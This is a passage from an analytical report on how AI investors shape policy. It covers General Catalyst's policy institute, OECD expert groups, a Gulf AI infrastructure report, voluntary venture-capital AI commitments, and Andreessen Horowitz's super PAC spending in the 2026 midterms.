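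A disclaimer states that the opinions are the authors' own and may differ from the official position of the OECD or its members. This is fair warning to a careful reader, but *Making digital regulation work* describes a delay of at least 12 months as "essential", and an official who receives a link to it sees the OECD's web address first. The OECD's name can also remain without the disclaimer. The Portuguese university Iscte stores a copy of the full study by Kilian and colleagues under a file name that begins with "OECD", although none of the three authors lists a post at the OECD.

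The OECD's name helps an investor because it makes the argument seem to come from an organisation with no money at stake, though it adds nothing to the evidence. Others can publish on the blog too. In September 2026 it carried a post about voluntary AI reporting, which the OECD filed under "civil society", so a group that opposed the delay could presumably have published a reply.

### What a formal seat requires

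A seat in the OECD's expert network is harder to get. Most of the experts are nominated by governments, the European Commission and four recognised groups, which represent business, trade unions, civil society and internet engineers. According to *Innovation and Technology*, by the business group Business at OECD, the group's digital committee also meets online twice a month, and its members attend the OECD's own committee meetings.

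The terms of reference (OECD, 2024) appoint experts for renewable one-year terms without pay. Experts must set aside the interests of whoever got them appointed and avoid even the appearance of a conflict of interest. If a conflict arises, they can withdraw from the discussion or send a replacement. Jäck's profile does not list such an appointment, so these rules probably did not cover her. The OECD therefore appears to have stricter rules for experts who speak on private video calls than for guests who publish on its website.

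People can easily mistake an affiliation with an international body for a seat on it. The World Economic Forum, which hosts the annual Davos meeting, has a profile of General Catalyst that lists three of the forum's centres, including one on technology. This suggests an affiliation, but it doesn't show that the firm wrote or decided anything there. A seat on the United Nations' new scientific panel on AI is a much bigger role. The General Assembly chose 40 experts from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. They serve for three years in a personal capacity and will write annual reports on AI's opportunities and risks.

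### How voluntary guidance gets into law

The OECD's expert groups cannot issue official guidance, but their drafts can still end up in legislation. The OECD's AI Principles are the best example:

1. In 2018 the OECD formed an informal expert group. Its participants included staff from IBM, Microsoft and DeepMind, as well as trade unionists and a privacy campaigner, according to the OECD.
2. The group wrote a proposal, which became the basis for the principles that governments adopted in May 2019.
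3. A working party of national officials now helps governments put the principles into practice, as the OECD explains.
4. Legislators borrow the OECD's language. The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system follows the OECD's revised definition of 2023 almost word for word.

That definition helps determine which products the Act covers, so a few words of voluntary guidance can eventually matter a great deal to companies.

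Policy institutes can get involved in drafting guidance more easily than legislation because less seems to depend on it. A bill needs a majority in a legislature and its opponents have good reason to turn up, but fewer people will fight over a text that isn't binding. An OECD expert group meets for about 90 minutes every six to eight weeks, and can decide by a bare majority if it fails to reach full consensus. The OECD expects participants to give at least two and a half hours a month, which almost any policy team could spare. Once governments have endorsed the text, critics who ignored the early meetings will find it much harder to change.

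The G7's voluntary code for developers of advanced AI may be going the same way. The OECD, with help from businesses, academics and civil society groups, drafted a framework for companies to report how they follow the code, and piloted the framework in 2024. The September 2026 blog post discusses how a new version can work alongside the EU AI Act. If regulators accepted these reports as evidence of compliance, the people who helped write the questions would have influenced how companies comply with a binding law.

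A guest post is much further from becoming law than principles that governments have adopted. Officials don't have to respond to it. There is no public evidence that the EU's negotiators relied on the institute's summary when they delayed the AI Act.

### India

In November 2024, two months after the institute's American launch, General Catalyst announced that it would expand the institute to India, covering the same five subjects. It promised to engage with Indian policymakers in support of "national and global resilience" and offered entrepreneurs "not just capital, but a platform and counsel" (General Catalyst, 2024).

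In public, at least, investors speak for the firm in India. It did not name anyone to run the Indian institute, and the person it quoted was Priya Mohan, an investment partner, whose statement MobiHealthNews also carried. General Catalyst had built its Indian business that June by merging with Venture Highway, an investment firm that Neeraj Arora, formerly WhatsApp's chief business officer, co-founded in 2014 (General Catalyst, *GC-VH Come Together to Unbox India and Venture Beyond*, 2024). Arora is now the firm's chief executive for India, the Middle East and North Africa, according to Pulse 2.0's *General Catalyst Commits $5 Billion To India Over Five Years*.

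It is unclear which parts of the Indian government the institute works with. The launch announcement names no ministry or state body. Fifteen months later, General Catalyst's *All In On India* (2026) reported that the institute had spent a year building partnerships between governments and innovators "across allied nations", again without naming any. The visible part of General Catalyst's list of the institute's work includes nothing on India.

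The investments are much better documented. In February 2026 General Catalyst pledged to invest $5 billion in India over five years. It announced the pledge at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, during a meeting of chief executives that Prime Minister Narendra Modi and the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, attended, according to Entrepreneur India's *General Catalyst Announces USD 5 Bn India Investment Over Five Years* (2026). General Catalyst's Indian companies include the grocery delivery service Zepto, the drone maker Raphe and the aircraft parts maker Jeh Aerospace.

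The firm attended the summit at a high level, but it has not claimed any part in drafting the official texts, and its account of the event describes no role for the institute. Business at OECD took part more formally. Its representative addressed the council of the Global Partnership on AI, whose members are governments, at the same summit.

Along with the pledge, General Catalyst argued that India's opportunity lies in "deploying AI at population scale, not in winning a frontier model ...". This may well be good advice, because training the most advanced models is extremely expensive and India already has digital public systems that could bring AI services to hundreds of millions of people. But General Catalyst owns part of Anthropic and Mistral, and a country that took the advice would be more likely to buy from those companies than to compete with them.

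General Catalyst's promise of $1 billion a year probably gets it more attention from Indian officials than any policy paper could. The promise is not binding, so officials have a reason to keep the firm happy while the money is arriving. The firm has not pointed to any Indian law or programme that changed because of its institute.

### The Gulf report

In December 2025 the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, published *From Crude to Compute* (Soliman, 2025), a report that the General Catalyst Institute helped to fund. Soliman proposed that Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman build a shared AI "stack" of chips, data centres, energy, models and applications. The United States designs the best chips but struggles to supply enough electricity, while the Gulf has energy and money but needs chips. Soliman estimated that the region could receive 5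 to 10 percent of the world's new AI processors over the next decade.

He asked the United States to:

- treat the Gulf states as "trusted AI allies" and avoid slow approvals for chip exports;
- create a faster route for their investments through CFIUS, the committee that screens foreign investment for security risks;
- support joint research, particularly in health.

He asked the Gulf states to connect their power grids, share computing capacity, align their data laws, create a joint AI investment fund and open regulatory sandboxes.

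Some of this would be very difficult. The cable network that links the six countries' grids can carry at most 1.2 gigawatts, and the countries use it mainly in emergencies. The data centre campus planned for Abu Dhabi is meant to reach 5 gigawatts, so the network could supply less than a quarter of the site's power. Soliman wants to expand the network but doesn't estimate the cost.

Critics would rather see the United States build with closer allies, such as Canada and Norway. Soliman replies that those countries cannot meet the demand alone, and that China will gain influence in the Gulf if America stays away. He concedes that while chips are scarce, each one that goes to the Gulf could mean one fewer for Europe. He proposes making more chips, possibly in the Gulf itself, and argues that the region has taken a role Europe failed to fill. His position is in tension with General Catalyst's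 campaign to build up European AI, because an investor can own companies in both regions, but those companies would compete for the same scarce chips.

Soliman would attach conditions to the faster investment route, covering who uses the technology, who works on site and where the hardware is. Keeping advanced chips away from China would depend largely on these conditions, yet he describes them in a single sentence and does not explain who would enforce them.

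#### Who paid, and who could gain

The report thanks the General Catalyst Institute for its "generosity" but does not give the sum. The Middle East Institute says it keeps "strict intellectual independence" and that the views are Soliman's own. However, General Catalyst lists the report among its institute's work and says the two organisations "partnered" on it, which suggests a closer relationship than a donation. Soliman is also a director at McLarty Associates, which advises clients on technology, finance and energy. The report discloses that job but not whether any of its clients are in the Gulf.

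The speakers at the launch were Soliman, Teresa Carlson of General Catalyst and Salman Ali, chief executive of Kouper, according to Middle East Institute's *The GCC AI Stack* (2025). Kouper uses AI to arrange care for patients after they leave hospital. General Catalyst was one of the investors in its $10 million funding, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Kouper is tackling transitions of care armed with $10M from General Catalyst*. So two of the three speakers came from the funder or a company it had backed. Ali's biography on the event page does not mention the investment. Kouper has no obvious connection to Gulf data centres, although the report recommends joint work on health.

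Anthropic could gain much more. Soliman includes it among the American companies that already work with Gulf sovereign wealth funds, and a faster investment review would make it easier for those funds to buy stakes in American AI developers. If the extra demand raised one developer's value by $10 billion, a venture fund with a 1 percent stake would gain $100 million, and its partners would receive a fifth of that, or $20 million. Soliman explains that Gulf investors can already limit scrutiny by taking passive stakes of under 10 percent, so his proposal would matter most for larger or more active investments, where the security worries are also greatest.

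The Gulf funds would benefit too. It is unclear whether any of them has invested in General Catalyst's own funds. If one has, the firm's institute helped pay for a report recommending that the US government treat one of the firm's investors more leniently.

#### Did anyone adopt it?

The report mostly supported a policy that Washington was already pursuing. President Trump promised a fast track for investors from allied countries in February 2025, and the United States approved the first chip exports under its new agreement with the Emirates in October, two months before the report came out. Later approvals are therefore poor evidence of the report's influence, and no government appears to have cited it as a reason for a decision.

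Soliman described Gulf energy as "stable" before the war. Alexander (2026), in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*, argues that the region is still well placed. But a 5-gigawatt campus cannot be moved when fighting starts, and Soliman did not estimate the risk of an attack on one. He mentioned the 2025 strike on Doha mainly as a reason to expect the Gulf states to cooperate.

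## What happens when investors write voluntary AI rules for startups?

In November 2023, ten months before General Catalyst launched its institute, 35 venture capital firms signed voluntary commitments on how startups should develop AI. A nonprofit that Hemant Taneja had co-founded wrote them, with feedback from the US Commerce Department. The commitments asked for sensible practices, such as safety testing, but no outsider was assigned to check whether the signatories followed them. The effort seems to have become inactive well before 2026.

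### Where the commitments came from

According to *Commerce Department and VC firms partner to encourage “responsible” AI use* (Confino, 2023), Taneja founded Responsible Innovation Labs (RIL) with two former executives of Stripe, a payments company that General Catalyst had backed. RIL is a charity with its own board, so it is an example of a nonprofit investor-backed institute. It promoted Taneja's theory that technology can both benefit society and earn strong returns. The Information reported that the theory attracted "a loud chorus of jeers" from other venture investors.

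RIL's early guidance covered subjects such as carbon accounting and the invasion of Ukraine. In 2023 RIL turned to AI, partly because large companies had whole teams working on responsible AI and startups did not. A person close to the project also told Confino that RIL wanted to prevent AI rules from favouring the biggest companies.

Responsible Innovation Labs' *Overview* lists the 20 members of the core working group, which met weekly that summer. Three, including Taneja, worked for General Catalyst. Others came from Anthropic, Meta, Salesforce and Hippocratic AI, the portfolio company that General Catalyst later proposed for a regulatory sandbox. Another member ran Credo AI, which sells AI governance software and would gain customers if startups took the commitments seriously. The list includes no trade union or consumer group, although RIL said that civil society took part in its wider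 coalition. The group was therefore well placed to write practical rules but had less reason to make them strict.

The Commerce Department's part was smaller than some of the coverage suggested. Confino described a joint effort, but a senior official told Axios only that the department had "provided feedback" about its priorities (*VC firms working with D.C. to "self-regulate" AI startup investing*, 2023). Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary and a former venture capitalist, spoke briefly at the launch in San Francisco and took no questions from the press, according to GovTech's *Tech leaders release AI safety principles with federal backing*. Her presence probably made the commitments look more official than they were.

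### What a signatory promised

The five commitments were roughly:

1. Get the whole organisation behind responsible AI, and set up internal governance for it.
2. Be appropriately transparent about AI systems and document them.
3. Forecast the risks and benefits.
4. Audit and test products for safety.
5. Keep making improvements.

RIL also published a 15-page Responsible AI Protocol on how to carry these out. It suggested ways to structure a responsible AI team, run safety tests and consult people outside the company, according to InvestmentNews' *Top VC firms pledge responsible strategy on AI startups*.

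Most of the commitments describe work for a startup, since investors don't build AI products. Axios reported that the draft asked venture firms to "consider" the commitments during due diligence, the checks an investor makes before buying a stake, and to encourage portfolio companies to do the same. Confino described much stronger terms, under which signatories would disclose safety evaluations and submit to regular audits. The weaker version is probably accurate for investors. Sherry, in *5 Steps Your Business Needs to Take to Build Responsible AI*, also says the 35 firms committed to "encouraging" their portfolio companies.

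Suppose a firm that signed the commitments is considering investing in a startup whose AI screens tenant applications. The firm learns that the startup has never tested the product for bias and recommends a test. The founder refuses, and the firm invests anyway. The firm has kept its promise under the weaker reading, because it considered the issue and encouraged the founder to act.

No one was responsible for catching firms that ignored the commitments altogether. GovTech found "no clear enforcement mechanism", and RIL does not seem to have announced any penalty for a breach, not even removal from the list of signatories. Gaurab Bansal, RIL's executive director, hoped that founders would watch the investors "and vice versa". This seems optimistic, because a founder who needs more money next year is unlikely to accuse an investor in public, and an investor who exposes a portfolio company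 reduces the value of its own stake.

That list grew quickly. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *Venture Coalition Commitments Encourage Responsible AI Development in Absence of Regulatory Guidance* counted more than 100 venture funds and other signatories. RIL reported more than 100 organisations, over 50 of them venture firms, in its tax filing, which Cause IQ's *Program areas at Responsible Innovation Labs* reproduces. In the same filing, RIL admitted that it needed better measures of its impact than the number of signatories.

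The commitments could still have done some good without enforcement. Lowenstein Sandler expected signatories to start asking startups for risk forecasts and testing plans. A founder who expects several investors to ask may well run the tests before the first meeting.

### "Absolutely not"

The loudest objections came from people who thought the commitments went too far. Marc Andreessen reposted an announcement of them with the words "Absolutely not". Some people in AI cancelled meetings with venture firms, saying such statements endangered open-source research and contributed to regulatory capture, in which an industry influences policy in its own favour. The head of one blockchain company called the signatories a "very helpful list to not accept money from", according to PYMNTS (2023).

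Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group Fast.AI, objected that nobody can "ensure" the safety of a general-purpose model, as the fourth commitment seemed to require, and that trying to do so would probably make models less safe. He is right that nobody can ensure it, because a model that drafts business emails can also draft fraudulent ones, and no test covers every use. But many startups use a model for a single job, such as summarising medical notes, and they can test how well it does that job.

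Other critics said that venture investors were not equipped to audit AI models, and that much of the text was about protecting the investors themselves. The first criticism is probably true of most firms, though they could hire qualified auditors.

Taneja replied the next day. He stressed the value of open source, including for security, and promised that government would hear from founders at every stage, not only companies with a presence in Washington. He also distinguished between a company's internal governance and regulation. In PYMNTS's account of the reply, he did not address Howard's point about testing.

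The organisers responded to the worry that the commitments would slow startups down by arguing that trust brings customers. Bansal told Axios (*Commerce boosts new effort on responsible AI for startups*, 2023) that building responsibility in at the start is "more efficient" than adding it later. The argument about trust is good when the customer bears the risk, as when a hospital buys diagnostic software, but much weaker when somebody else does. For example, a landlord may be happy with screening software that wrongly rejects good tenants, as long as enough good ones remain.

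The signatories disagreed about whether the commitments would lead to regulation. "This is not regulation," said Ganesh Bell of Insight Partners in Venture Daily's *Top VC Firms Unite to Create Protocol*. Shahin Farshchi of Lux Capital told the same newsletter that he expected the group's work to result in regulation that would also help the technology advance. The Commerce official had also called voluntary commitments a possible "bridge to regulation", so Andreessen had some reason to worry.

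### A substitute for law?

The opposite criticism is that a promise like this lets an industry avoid binding rules. PYMNTS had already reported an AI policy group's view that promising self-regulation is the same as no regulation. Axios wrote that the venture firms' effort was partly about "heading off top-down government regulation" that might reduce their returns. According to MeriTalk, Taneja said that rebuilding trust in technology companies was "less about regulation" and more about governance and self-regulation.

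Bansal said investors should lead even if regulators did not act soon. That is reasonable, because passing a law takes years and startups were already selling AI products. A voluntary code does no harm if legislators treat it as a stopgap.

General Catalyst also used the commitments in its lobbying. Three weeks after the launch, Carlson cited them in her statement to the Senate forum on AI and national security. She asked the government to help lower the cost of computing power and to seek uniform, "pro-innovation" rules among American allies. She said the firm did not make "these asks" without offering commitments of its own. The government would have spent money in exchange for commitments that nobody could enforce.

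Congress still had not passed a general AI law three years later, but the commitments are very unlikely to have been an important reason. Much larger companies had made voluntary promises to the White House months earlier, and the later fight in Congress was mostly about state laws.

### Are the commitments still active?

RIL probably still existed in 2026, but its AI commitments look dormant. ProPublica's *Responsible Innovation Labs Inc* shows that RIL raised $2.49 million in 2024, spent $1.14 million, and ended the year with $1.56 million in net assets. Ford Foundation's *Responsible Innovation Labs, Inc* lists a $500,000 general support grant that RIL received in March 2025 and that runs to December 2026. At RIL's 2024 rate of spending, its net assets and the grant would have lasted until about October 2026 without other donations.

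The filings list Taneja as an unpaid director but do not show how much General Catalyst gave, if anything. For 2024, they list two staff members among the key employees, which suggests the organisation was too small to monitor 100 signatories.

Responsible Innovation Labs listed three items on its newsletter's resources page between the launch and the end of 2025, two about the 2024 American elections and one about founders and human flourishing. RIL does not appear to have published an update on the AI commitments in 2026, or ever to have reported how many signatories kept them. It lost its partner in government when the Biden administration left office in January 2025.

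### A toolkit and a survey

Some firms went on to develop their own methods. Radical Ventures, a signatory that invests only in AI, published the framework it uses to assess startups. Morris and Rosenberg explain in *Underwriting Responsible AI* that the firm scores each threat by how likely it is and how much damage it would do, then considers how to reduce it. If a startup needs expensive safety testing, for example, the firm can invest enough to pay for it. The framework is more useful than a general promise, although Radical says it should guide discussion and not serve as a checklist.

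In June 2025 three organisations began a broader effort to establish shared practices before regulation made them necessary. They were Project Liberty Institute (2025), which works on data and AI policy; VentureESG, a network of more than 550 venture firms; and ImpactVC, a community of more than 700 venture investors who seek social benefits as well as profits. VentureESG seems to have since become Reframe Venture, which has the same chief executive and research lead.

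The partners released a due diligence toolkit in December 2025 and called it the first practical framework designed for venture investing, though RIL's protocol and Radical's framework arguably came earlier. The new group differs from RIL mainly in concentrating on tools and research rather than a public pledge, and in paying more attention to venture firms' outside investors. Those investors can refuse to put money into a firm's next fund, so their questions may influence the firm more than a pledge it has signed.

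The group published its survey in March 2026. *Pioneering VC Survey* (Fehlinger, 2026) reports that over 90 percent of respondents saw major investment opportunities in AI infrastructure that prioritises responsible design, including tools for checking and governing AI systems. Seventy-three percent thought companies with stronger data and AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, as did 83 percent of investors with more than five years' experience.

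The survey had 56 respondents, so 73 percent is about 41 people. Even if the researchers had picked them at random from all venture investors, the true figure could easily be 12 percentage points higher or lower. Self-selection is a bigger problem, because the organisers run networks for investors who already care about responsible investing, and sceptics like Andreessen probably don't fill in their questionnaires. The researchers also interviewed 30 venture investors and outside investors, who together manage more than $500 billion, but the amount they manage doesn't make such a small sample more representative.

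An investor who sees an opportunity in AI auditing companies wants to own businesses that sell audits, and does not necessarily require audits from the other companies in her portfolio. But she would profit from a law that made audits compulsory, so investors' interests do not always favour lighter regulation.

### Funding terms and board seats

Investors can influence startups in ways governments cannot, because a startup needs their money and often gives them a say in how it is run. Before investing, a firm can insist that the startup test its product. It can use the investment contract to require, for example, that the startup maintain a testing programme or report serious incidents. After investing, it can raise problems with the board or decline to join the next funding round. The World Economic Forum's *Responsible AI Playbook for Investors* (2024) recommends working through boards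 to establish AI policies and hold directors accountable for them.

Paladin Capital Group's *Investment Principles and Commitments on Trust, Safety, and Security* comes closer to using this lever than RIL's commitments did. Its 21 signatories, including the NATO Innovation Fund, promise to "ensure" that companies test their AI models robustly and adopt suitable industry practices, such as NIST's voluntary AI risk management framework. They may write these promises into investment contracts where appropriate. A startup that agreed to the framework in a contract would have a legal duty to its investor to follow it.

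However, the code covers only new investments in which the signatory leads the funding round, and signatories promise their best efforts "if at all possible". Companies can also choose how they comply.

Even a determined investor has limited power over a startup. Venture firms rarely control a company on their own, as Axios noted, although together they may own most of it. A firm with one of five board seats can complain about a missing safety test but can't order the company to run it. A firm has the most bargaining power before it invests, but a popular founder can take money from an investor who sets fewer conditions. Enforcement also costs the investor money. If a six-month delay for testing cut a startup's value by $20 million, a fund with a 10 percent stake would lose $2 million, while most of the benefit might go to people with no stake in the company.

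There seems to be no public case of a venture firm withholding money, suing a startup or removing an executive because the startup broke a commitment on responsible AI. This is fairly weak evidence that it never happens, since investment contracts and board meetings are private and a firm that drops a deal rarely announces why. Radical hoped that other investors would share redacted cases to build a collection of examples. Outsiders would learn far more from such a collection than from another list of signatories.

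In the best-known case of investors putting pressure on an AI company's board, they sought to reverse the board's decision to dismiss its chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman three days after RIL's launch. Axios' *Why Silicon Valley doesn't agree on AI's future* (2023) reports that tension had been growing between Altman and some directors over how much to prioritise business expansion, and that several investors were at the centre of the push to rehire him. One was Khosla Ventures, which RIL had named as a supporter in a tax filing reproduced in Impala's *Responsible Innovation Labs Inc*. People still dispute why the board acted, so this was not a simple contest between safety and profit. The investors had no vote on the board, but Altman was back within five days.

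## Who else with a financial stake in AI funds policy work?

Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder answered the startup commitments with "Absolutely not", has put far more money into politics than General Catalyst's institute has probably cost. By May 2026 the firm had given more than $115 million to political committees for the midterm elections, according to a New York Times count reported in Engadget's *Andreessen Horowitz is the midterm elections' biggest donor*. That would pay for a policy staff of twenty for about 19 years at the $6 million a year estimated earlier, though some of the money probably went to the firm's cryptocurrency causes.

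Others with a financial stake in AI have supported policy work in less public ways. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, led a federal commission on AI and then funded its private successor. Joe Lonsdale, a venture investor, founded an institute that promotes state laws. Several philanthropies that fund AI policy work own shares in Anthropic or have funders who owned them.

### Andreessen Horowitz's lobbying and donations

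The firm's in-house policy team, which includes people from both parties, wrote its submission on the AI Action Plan. *a16z spends $1.49M in Washington lobbying, while rivals mostly sit out* reports that the firm first listed the annual defence bill among its lobbying subjects in 2023 and first named the National Security Council in its filings in 2024. The firm's election donations are more than 70 times the $1.49M it spent on lobbying, although the two figures cover different periods.

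Spending $115 million could make financial sense for the firm, which manages more than $100 billion. If its partners keep a fifth of any further profit, they would recover that amount once the holdings had gained about $580 million, or 0.6 percent. If the donations had a one in ten chance of changing policy, the change would have to raise the value of the holdings by about 6 percent for the partners to break even on average. This is a rough estimate, since many of the holdings have little to do with AI and some will never make a profit. A firm with a tenth of the assets would need ten times the percentage gain to recover the same amount, which may be why most venture firms don't spend this much.

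The policy it wants would probably raise the value of its holdings, since preemption and light federal rules would lower its companies' costs. The effect of its support for open models is less clear, because open models help some of those companies and could hurt others.

In 2024 Andreessen and Horowitz gave AI policy as one reason for supporting Donald Trump, and also complained that they had never managed to meet President Biden. Masnick (2026), in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, points out that the Trump administration has since made Anthropic turn off two models and OpenAI limit the release of another, and that the two investors have not objected. He concludes that they cared more about access than policy. Their silence is weak evidence for that, because their firm asks for federal tests of dangerous models in its roadmap, and the restrictions fell on large developers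 rather than on most of its startups.

### Leading the Future

In August 2025 the firm helped found Leading the Future, a super PAC that planned to spend $100 million on elections, according to Fortune (2025). A super PAC is a political committee that can accept unlimited donations from people and companies and spends them independently of the candidates it supports.

Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found that one AI super PAC had received a total of $125 million from Andreessen Horowitz, the firm's two founders, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. Andreessen and Horowitz each personally gave $25 million, according to Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*. All the super PAC's new money in the first quarter of 2026 came from venture capitalists, according to Axios' *AI influence network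 takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

Leading the Future wants light regulation and federal preemption of state AI laws. Its organisers, Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, deny seeking deregulation and say they want "sensible guardrails", according to The Decoder's *Tech investors and AI firms are launching a US political network*. In a statement that NOTUS published, they argued that leadership in AI will determine economic growth and national security, and that "demagoguery" could make the country fall behind.

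Leading the Future channels most of its spending through other committees. Of the about $52 million it had paid out by early November, $20 million went to Think Big, which targets Democrats, and $20 million to American Mission, which targets Republicans. A third committee, Building the Future, promotes data centres and began running ads in mid-October, according to Citation Needed.

Federal law requires the super PAC, Leading the Future, to disclose its donors. But its network also includes Build American AI, a social welfare organisation that does not have to, and Citation Needed argues that moving money through these layers obscures its source. The Intercept also found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. Presumably the filings list the corporations but not whom they then paid. A watchdog group alleges that this routing violates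 federal disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

Voters learn even less from the ads. Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns by the AI super PACs and found that many never mentioned AI. Think Big praised a Utah Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA", while American Mission called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". An investor who publishes a policy paper at least explains what they want. Someone who votes for a candidate because of an ad about Trump has not expressed an opinion on AI.

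### The New York primary and a former partner's criticism

The rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards. Koltai reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action. Anthropic is a General Catalyst portfolio company, so one of that firm's investments is helping to fund Andreessen Horowitz's opponents. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic prohibited the use of its money on elections. The condition may matter little in practice, because the nonprofit can use Anthropic's money for other work and spend more of its remaining donations on elections.

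The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress. Sataua reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June 2026 Democratic primary and that Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who also supported AI regulation and had campaigned on AI safety. "I won't be taking my cues from either of you," Lasher told the AI companies on election night, Fortune (2026) reported.

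The spending may still have worked if its aim was to frighten other legislators. Less than two weeks before the vote, John O'Farrell (2026) argued in the New York Times that the network existed to intimidate politicians who engaged too aggressively with AI regulation. O'Farrell was the first general partner Andreessen Horowitz hired from outside, in 2010, according to Wilkins, in *Andreessen Horowitz Partner Quit Firm*. His article, *We Can't Let My Former V.C. Colleagues Buy Off Our Democracy*, called the firm's political spending "a huge mistake" and noted that the network's ads against Bores hardly mentioned AI. One ad claimed that Bores had made his money developing technology for immigration enforcement, which Bores said was false.

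O'Farrell also opposed Public First's spending, which makes it harder to dismiss him as a partisan for stricter rules. He disclosed that he might give money to campaigns exposing the AI lobby. According to Wilkins's headline, he quit the firm in horror, but O'Farrell's essay gives no reason for his departure. He cites no internal discussion about intimidation and presents the charge as his own view. The charge is hard to test because legislators who drop a bill for fear of an advertising campaign rarely say so.

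He suggested several better uses for the money, including endowing policy institutes to study issues such as job losses and how to share AI's economic gains. That would probably do more good than attack ads. But an institute endowed by AI investors would have the same problem as General Catalyst's, unless the investors gave up control of what it published.

### What the money bought in November

Before the general election, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, one had lost and two had yet to face voters, according to an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office. At the end of June, Leading the Future held $31.5 million, while the bipartisan Public First super PAC held about $494,000, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

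It then spent only about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Sledge calculated in late October that just 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Observers told him the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become.

The results in four close races where the network had spent money were poor:

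| Race | Candidate backed | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (Republican) | $4.8 million | Lost |
| Montana, 1st District | Aaron Flint (Republican) | $590,000 | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | $509,000, in the primary | Lost |
| Florida, 25th District | Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | $260,000 | Won |

The South Carolina figure comes from Sataua. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, puts it at nearly $4.1 million. Graham's opponent used the support against her, calling her "Data Center Darline".

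These losses are weaker evidence of voters' views on AI than they seem, because Democrats did well across the country and most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. In the Florida race, for example, Public First spent $857,000 on the Republican who lost to Moskowitz. The ballot measures are better evidence. According to Stan, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41.

The good record in the primaries is no more informative, because a committee can get a high success rate by making small donations to candidates who were going to win anyway. White (2026) reports in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC on which Leading the Future modelled itself, claimed winners in 86 of 93 races, but it won 10 of the 18 that were competitive. Donations to safe candidates may still buy goodwill from people who will sit in Congress for years. Leading the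 Future ended the elections with just over $20 million, enough to threaten a few more legislators with the kind of opposition Bores faced.

### Eric Schmidt's commission and its successor

Schmidt influenced policy through advice rather than elections. He and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, led the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal body that advised Congress and the president. Its members included executives from Google, Oracle and Amazon, which all compete for defence contracts. The commission called for much more federal spending on AI, including hundreds of millions of dollars in the 2022 defence bill. In September 2021 it said on Twitter that its work had "inspired hundreds of bills".

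Ben Winters (2022), a lawyer at the privacy group EPIC, set out the group's criticism in *Playing Both Sides*. He reported that Schmidt's financial disclosure ran to 38 pages, far longer than those of his fellow commissioners, and that none of it was public. When EPIC requested the commission's records under the Freedom of Information Act, the government withheld the whole document. Winters used other sources to list some of Schmidt's investments, including Rebellion Defense, which makes AI for the military and had won several government contracts, the AI company Abacus.AI, and a 20 percent stake in the hedge fund D. E. Shaw.

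In Schmidt's defence, Winters's account implies that Schmidt did tell the government what he owned, so officials could check his interests against the commission's recommendations, although readers of its reports could not. Many people without AI investments also wanted the United States to spend more to compete with China, and a commission on AI would have been worse without anyone who had run a large technology company. EPIC also has a position, as it campaigns for binding limits on AI. But the commission could have published a shorter list of Schmidt's AI investments with little effort, and readers could then have judged for themselves.

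More military spending on AI would probably raise the value of a company like Rebellion Defense. The effect of public research funding is less certain, because a grant might help a competitor. Schmidt could have been sincere and still have found it easier to believe in a policy that suited his investments.

EPIC had to sue to make the commission open its meetings and records, and won. Later Schmidt, Work and the commission's executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, formed the Special Competitive Studies Project with money from a fund of Schmidt and his wife, Wendy. Winters called it a "privatized version" of the commission. The open-government laws EPIC had used don't apply to private bodies, so largely the same leaders could continue the work without having to hold public meetings. The new project soon published a blog post that, in Winters's account, dismissed protective AI regulation as "virtue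 signaling".

Schmidt's philanthropic initiative, Schmidt Futures, also supported people inside the government. Winters cites a Politico report that it had indirectly paid an official's salary while he worked at the White House science office. The office's lawyers urged another staff member to withdraw from a fellowship that Schmidt Futures funded.

### Joe Lonsdale and the Cicero Institute

Lonsdale works on both federal and state politics. He co-founded Palantir, which sells data analysis software, and The Texas Tribune (2026) names him among the backers of Leading the Future. He also founded the Cicero Institute, a nonprofit that promotes state legislation. These efforts could conflict, since national AI rules would leave state legislators with less to decide.

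A state AI bill could raise or lower the value of his investments. A bill that required state agencies to buy more AI software would probably help companies like Palantir, while one that let residents sue over an AI system's decisions would probably cost them money.

### Philanthropies with a stake in Anthropic

Philanthropies fund much of the work that favours stricter AI rules, and some of their money comes from people who invested in AI. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its funds from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021.

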